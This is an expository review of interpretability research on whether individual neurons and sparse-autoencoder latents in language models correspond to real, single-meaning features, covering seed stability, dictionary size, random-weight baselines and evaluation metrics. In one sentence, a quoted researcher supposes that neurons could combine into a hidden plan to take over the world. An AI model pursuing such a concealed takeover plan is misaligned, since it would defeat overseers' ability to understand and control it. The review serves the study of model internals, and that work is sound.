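This result is about how few units matter for subject-verb agreement, which is a simple task. It doesn't show whether each unit has a clear meaning. In a further case study, the prompts required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

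### How many neurons have one main job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, had helped popularize the idea of polysemantic neurons. His main example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face.

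Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He blames the many unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

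His evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. The audit looked at neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. This is an easier standard than one meaning per neuron, because a neuron that is positive on French text and negative on recipes counts as two poles with one job each.

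Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Mowshowitz warns that this is not directly comparable with the new 90% figure. A fairer comparison is Cammarata's recheck of GPT-2 XL, which finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron's history may explain why it fires on "do it yourself", but anyone who used it to detect "iy" would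 still get false alarms.

Nanda also worries about completeness, because understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing what it does in combination with others. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The same objection applies to dictionaries, and their reconstruction error leaves a further part of the activations unexplained.

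In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, the team kept only the most active neurons in each layer of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the others to zero. This model divides its MLP layers into parts called experts and uses only some of them on each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by just 2.9%, though the team did not alter one expert that is always active.

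The sparsity figures came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold, so a person trying to follow one of its predictions has more neurons to examine.

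The choice of text matters here as much as it does for dictionaries. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but points out that one original purpose of the field was to predict behaviour in untested situations. A neuron that has one function on ordinary text may have another on unusual prompts.

None of these figures compares neurons and latents under one standard. In the 2023 blind ratings, latents scored far above neurons, but that was in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons. Researchers could now repeat such ratings on Qwen3-32B, for which Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. However, that dictionary describes the residual stream, where neurons can't directly replace latents because the coordinates are arbitrary. Even if most MLP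 neurons are interpretable, decomposing the residual stream will still require directions from another source.

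## Whether latents are the model's features or artifacts of the dictionary

A dictionary can supply directions for decomposing the residual stream, but this doesn't establish that the model itself works with those directions. The realist view is that it does, at least approximately. The argument for realism has four premises:

1. The model represents its features as directions in activation space.
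2. Each feature is absent from most tokens.
3. Only one dictionary reconstructs the activations accurately with few active latents, and its columns are the feature directions.
4. A trained autoencoder finds that dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might identify a set of "true features", according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). That paper calls such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features is made up of smaller ones).

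### Directions and sparsity

Some models represent days and months as circles, so not every feature is a single direction. A realist, who holds that latents are the model's features, can limit the argument to features that are directions, but then needs a way to tell which latents correspond to those features. A latent that covers the Tuesday part of a circle looks much like one for Arabic script, since each has one decoder column and fires on an easily described set of tokens.

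Features also don't have to be sparse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare. Some dense latents in language models seem to track real properties, such as a token's position. The sparse features may still be real, but the autoencoder has to reconstruct sparse and dense features together, so a sparsity penalty that suits one kind may distort the latents for the other.

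### Is there only one sparse dictionary?

A theorem in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the uniqueness premise some support. It applies to two dictionaries of the same size that both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active latents. Within each dictionary, no two different codes of that sparsity can give the same activation. If the data include a suitable set of examples, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their columns.

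For n latents, this set contains k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents. With 16 latents and k = 3, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800. Fewer can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues trained TopK and ReLU autoencoders on 50,000 examples built from 16 known features in eight dimensions. The TopK columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But for 16,384 latents and k = 64, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. Dictionaries for language models also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are unique.

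The theorem also compares only dictionaries of equal size. Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size by stitching, or moving latents from one dictionary into another. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and two from Gemma Scope. Inserting a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one should lower the reconstruction error if the smaller one lacks that information, and raise it if the smaller one already covers the same direction. For example, if the smaller dictionary reconstructs a unit-length activation d exactly, a second latent with column d and value 1 changes the reconstruction to 2d, raising the squared error from 0 to 1.

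In GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to lower the error if the latent's cosine similarity to every column of the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and tended to raise it otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure". On text where it fired, the squared error was 3.29 with the smallest dictionary and 2.52 with the larger one, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

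### Taking latents apart

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem if their latents combine several features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder on the columns of another dictionary. It rewrites each column as a sum of a few "meta-latents". It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 columns, with an average of four active per column.

The decoder column for the Albert Einstein latent decomposed into a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and picked the latent's own description from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 latents trained directly on activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries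 are often not atomic.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Suppose the model has a separate feature for Einstein with the direction 0.6s + 0.8u, where s is the direction for scientists and u is a perpendicular direction that no other feature uses. The meta-autoencoder has only one meta-latent for every 21 columns, so it would probably keep s and drop u, even though u accounts for 64% of the squared length. The actual meta-latents explained only 55% of the columns' variance. Some also look more like associations than parts. For example, the column for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities.

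The evidence from stitching is harder for a realist to answer. Small dictionaries omit information, and training encourages large ones to combine features that the model represents separately. A whole dictionary can match the model's features only at a size where neither happens, and Leask and colleagues found no such size. However, they studied only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

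### What each variant can detect

The choice of encoder also affects which latents a dictionary contains. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder suits a particular arrangement of concepts in activation space. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction at lengths 1, 2 and 3. A latent can fire only on the concept at length 3 or, with its encoder row reversed, only on the concept at length 1, but no single latent can fire only on the concept at length 2.

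A TopK encoder selects latents by comparing them with each other, so it separates concepts by angle. If all its biases are zero, scaling up an activation scales every pre-activation by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the encoder selects the same latents regardless of the activation's length. Its fixed number of active latents is also a poor fit if some concepts occupy one dimension and others several.

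Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, another autoencoder, to handle both kinds of variation, and report that it finds concepts the standard variants miss. So two variants with the same error and L0 can contain different latents, and we can't tell from either number which set is closer to the model's features.

### Latents that recur across random seeds

Even if one best dictionary exists, training may not find it. The loss has many local minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random seed that sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on an MLP output of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, changing only the seed.

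Latents from dictionaries trained with different seeds were matched one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the others.

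Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single run therefore leaves out latents that another run would find. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher k, but rose with longer training.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of about 0.80 between the matched columns of TopK dictionaries for language models. But the average could be that high even if a group of latents didn't recur. For example, it would be 0.80 if 75% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35.

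Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The table compares variants, counting latents as stable if they recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%:

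| Variant | L0 | Unexplained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable. But removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This difference in number roughly accounts for unstable latents firing less often. The descriptions of unstable latents also more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

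### Different latents, same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree on every latent in a group and still cover the same part of activation space. Suppose one has four perpendicular columns of length 1, which serve as coordinate axes. The other has the columns

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every cosine similarity between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent would count as recurring.

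Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than stable ones, and the subspace from one run approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. In a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. The latents for those 20 recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time, while those for the other 80 recurred almost perfectly.

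Some of the overlap in GPT-2 is expected by chance, because the unstable latents' effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. The comparison also covered smaller subspaces, where chance overlap is lower, but the team doesn't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is a feature of the model either, and Lamsiyah and colleagues write that recurrence alone does not validate a latent's meaning. If the training loss favours a mixture of two features, every seed may produce the same mixture. Absorption could recur for the same reason.

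### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

The realist argument also assumes that the structure in the activations comes from the model's training, but some of it could come from the text. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether each latent fired on marked tokens.

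In the larger models, trained and random transformers often had similar scores. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with new random noise at every occurrence, so the same token no longer had a consistent vector.

Part of the explanation may be that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. If an input is Dz, where z is a sparse code, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change but the code stays the same, so an autoencoder can still find latents that fire in a regular pattern. In a toy experiment, passing data through a random MLP even made it look sparser.

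The latents themselves did differ. Those in random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those in trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract latents. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that description scores can fail to reveal this difference, not that dictionaries for trained models miss what those models have learned.

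Recurrence across seeds is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although description scores could still be high. The trained model's stable latents therefore depend on something it learned. This is some of the best evidence that those latents are the model's features rather than artifacts of the dictionary, though it doesn't establish that each one is a basic unit.

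### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, the decoder columns stay fixed at random directions while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder rows stay fixed while the decoder and thresholds learn. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline trains the decoder columns but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at or above 0.8.

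The main experiments used 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, the unexplained variance was 15% with full training, 21% with the soft-frozen decoder, 42% with the frozen decoder and 40% with the frozen encoder. Descriptions of BatchTopK latents were 90% accurate with full training and 88% with the soft-frozen decoder. Classifiers using a single latent scored 0.70 with both full training and the frozen decoder at an L0 of 225, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With so many latents, one may match a concept by chance.

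An editing test measured whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. Fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78. The choice of latents to change is learned, so a combination can succeed even if no single latent represents the country.

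*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that these baselines match full training. This holds mainly for the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A decoder column that has moved as far as allowed has the form 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is its random starting direction and v is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely, so it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature. If the starting directions are uniformly random, their typical similarity to a feature in this 2,304-dimensional space is only about 0.02. This baseline also trains its encoder without restriction.

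The paper suggests that ordinary training may work similarly, making small adjustments to random directions. This can't be true of latents that recur across seeds. If two columns have independent random parts and the same learned part v, their cosine similarity is about 0.6², or 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed to count as recurring. The stable latents in GPT-2 must therefore have moved further from their starting points.

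The baselines show that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to establish that a dictionary has found the model's features. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

### Problems that averages hide

Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, although a few latents contribute much more than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) proposed weighting latents by dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token. Across hundreds of dictionaries, the ten most frequent latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some dictionaries.

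Suppose a dictionary has 990 latents with a description score of 0.9 and ten with a score of 0.5. The plain average is 0.896, but if those ten account for 30% of the activation, the activation-weighted average is 0.78. Zhang and Wang found that dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant, meaning that other latents had nearly the same decoder direction. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because a dictionary can look monosemantic on average even when its most influential latents are not.

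Redundancy is direct evidence against the view that each latent is a feature of the model, since two latents with nearly the same direction are unlikely to be two separate features. Poor interpretability is weaker evidence, because dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs, can reflect directions the model uses even if no short description fits them.

### Useful descriptions without basic units

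An intermediate view is that latents describe real structure in the activations, but other sets of latents could describe it equally well. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose its size to suit the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition. It also recommends reporting duplicate latents and stability across seeds, and testing whether a latent is necessary, sufficient and specific for its supposed effect.

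Such causal tests can expose a bad latent, but they can't distinguish realism from the intermediate view, because adding the Einstein column might make a model write about Einstein whether the column is a basic unit or a useful combination of smaller ones.

A better test would split the column into the part that the meta-latents reconstruct and the remainder. Researchers could add each part separately to the model's activations and measure the effect on words such as "relativity". If the reconstructed part had as strong an effect as the whole column, the model would not need a separate Einstein feature to produce it. If most of the effect depended on the remainder, and random vectors of the same length had no such effect, this would support the view that the latent is one of the model's features.

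Another test is to compare dictionaries of different sizes and architectures. If realism is right, then beyond some size, larger dictionaries will add rare features without replacing the latents already there, and different architectures will converge on the same latents. If the intermediate view is right, the latents should keep changing with size and architecture, even as the dictionaries remain equally useful.

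For unstable latents, researchers could compare edits along the decoder columns from two seeds with edits along random directions in the same subspace. If one set of columns had much more specific effects on the output, the model would seem to use those directions in particular. If all the sets had equally specific effects, the choice between them would be as arbitrary as the choice of axes in the residual stream.
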